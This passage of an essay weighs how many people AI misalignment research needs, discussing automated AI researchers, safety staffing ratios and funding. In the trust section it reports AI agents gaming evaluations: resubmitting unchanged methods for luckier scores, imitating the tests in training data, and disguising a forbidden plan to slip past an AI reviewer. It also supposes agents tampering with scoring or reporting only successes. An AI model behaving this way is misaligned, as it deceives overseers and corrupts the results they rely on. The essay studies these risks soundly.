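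Another experiment was closer to commercial practice. Claude Sonnet 5, a somewhat weaker model, spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on only about 2,400 examples raised that version's alignment score on the Petri audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Sonnet was optimising for that same audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training. The result covers the ten chosen failures and shows little about the model's behaviour outside them.

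### Can people trust the results?

Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In other cases, agents built training data that imitated the tests, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three in its run, and none became a reported result.

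These figures cover only the cheating that the researchers detected. Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents and also confirmed suspected cases, so the agents and the reviewer could share blind spots. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that tried harder could tamper with the scoring or report only its successful runs.

Much of the work on misalignment has no independent test, which makes wrong answers harder to catch. If a future system might be concealing a plan, people may not be able to tell whether a method has removed the plan or hidden it better. Chen and colleagues point out that an automated researcher has nothing to optimise when a failure is new, rare or too mild in today's models for anyone to have built a test. Some failures may also appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each experiment slow.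 They worry that alignment may then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

AI labour therefore needs its own relevance share. Suppose automated researchers added 15,000 units of useful work to misalignment's 5,000 in the earlier example. Misalignment would then match the 20,000 units of political work and lose its 4-to-1 advantage. But if all 15,000 went to failures that already have good tests, and most of the danger came from failures that don't, one more person working on the second kind would be almost as valuable as before.

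AI labour will probably help with the measurable part of misalignment sooner than with political problems. An agent can try a training method and learn the result within an hour. It can draft a bill as quickly, but then the legislature has to debate it, and a court may take years to decide what it means. The exception is technical work on power concentration. A researcher who plants a secret loyalty in a model knows it is there, so she can use the model to test automated detection methods.

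Earlier human work still has value when research is automated. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from one run on flattery, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%. This was a single comparison, but on most problems the agents also converged on methods that people had already published. People also built the tests. Early research of this kind has a much larger effect if thousands of automated attempts later depend on it.

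### Few people compared with what?

In absolute numbers, misalignment is still a small field. According to 80,000 Hours, the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees, probably more than the whole field of technical AI safety. But the shortage of people may not last. If a third of the people finishing fellowships in 2026 found jobs in technical safety, they would outnumber everyone who worked in the field in 2025.

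The case for a shortage is much stronger when we compare safety with the effort to make AI more capable. At the four companies in Olson's count, about 29 people did other work for each person who worked on safety. Singh reports that 29 new independent AI laboratories raised a combined $23 billion in two years. One of them, Safe Superintelligence, has received $8 billion and says that a safe superintelligence is its only goal. It is trying to build the superintelligence as well as make it safe, and it doesn't say how it divides the money. Counting all $8 billion as safety spending would make misalignment one of the best-funded causes in the world. Without that money, specialist safety grants remain tiny beside the industry's investment.

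A low ratio alone doesn't prove that more safety workers are needed. Aircraft makers employ far more people to build planes than to investigate crashes, and flying is very safe. The ratio matters for AI because capabilities researchers keep producing new kinds of systems, and safety researchers have to find out how each fails before the next replaces it.

It is hardest to judge whether the field has too few people for the difficulty of the problem, since nobody knows how difficult the problem is. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that 80,000 Hours cites, 70% wanted AI safety research to get more priority, and a majority thought alignment was harder than other problems in AI. OpenAI's decision to stop work on its own best models suggests that at least one leading developer lacked safeguards it considered adequate. Automated researchers might soon make up much of the shortfall in work on failures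 that people can already measure. But the field is very probably too small to deal with hidden failures, and more junior researchers alone won't fix that. It most needs people who can devise a convincing test for a failure that nobody yet knows how to detect.
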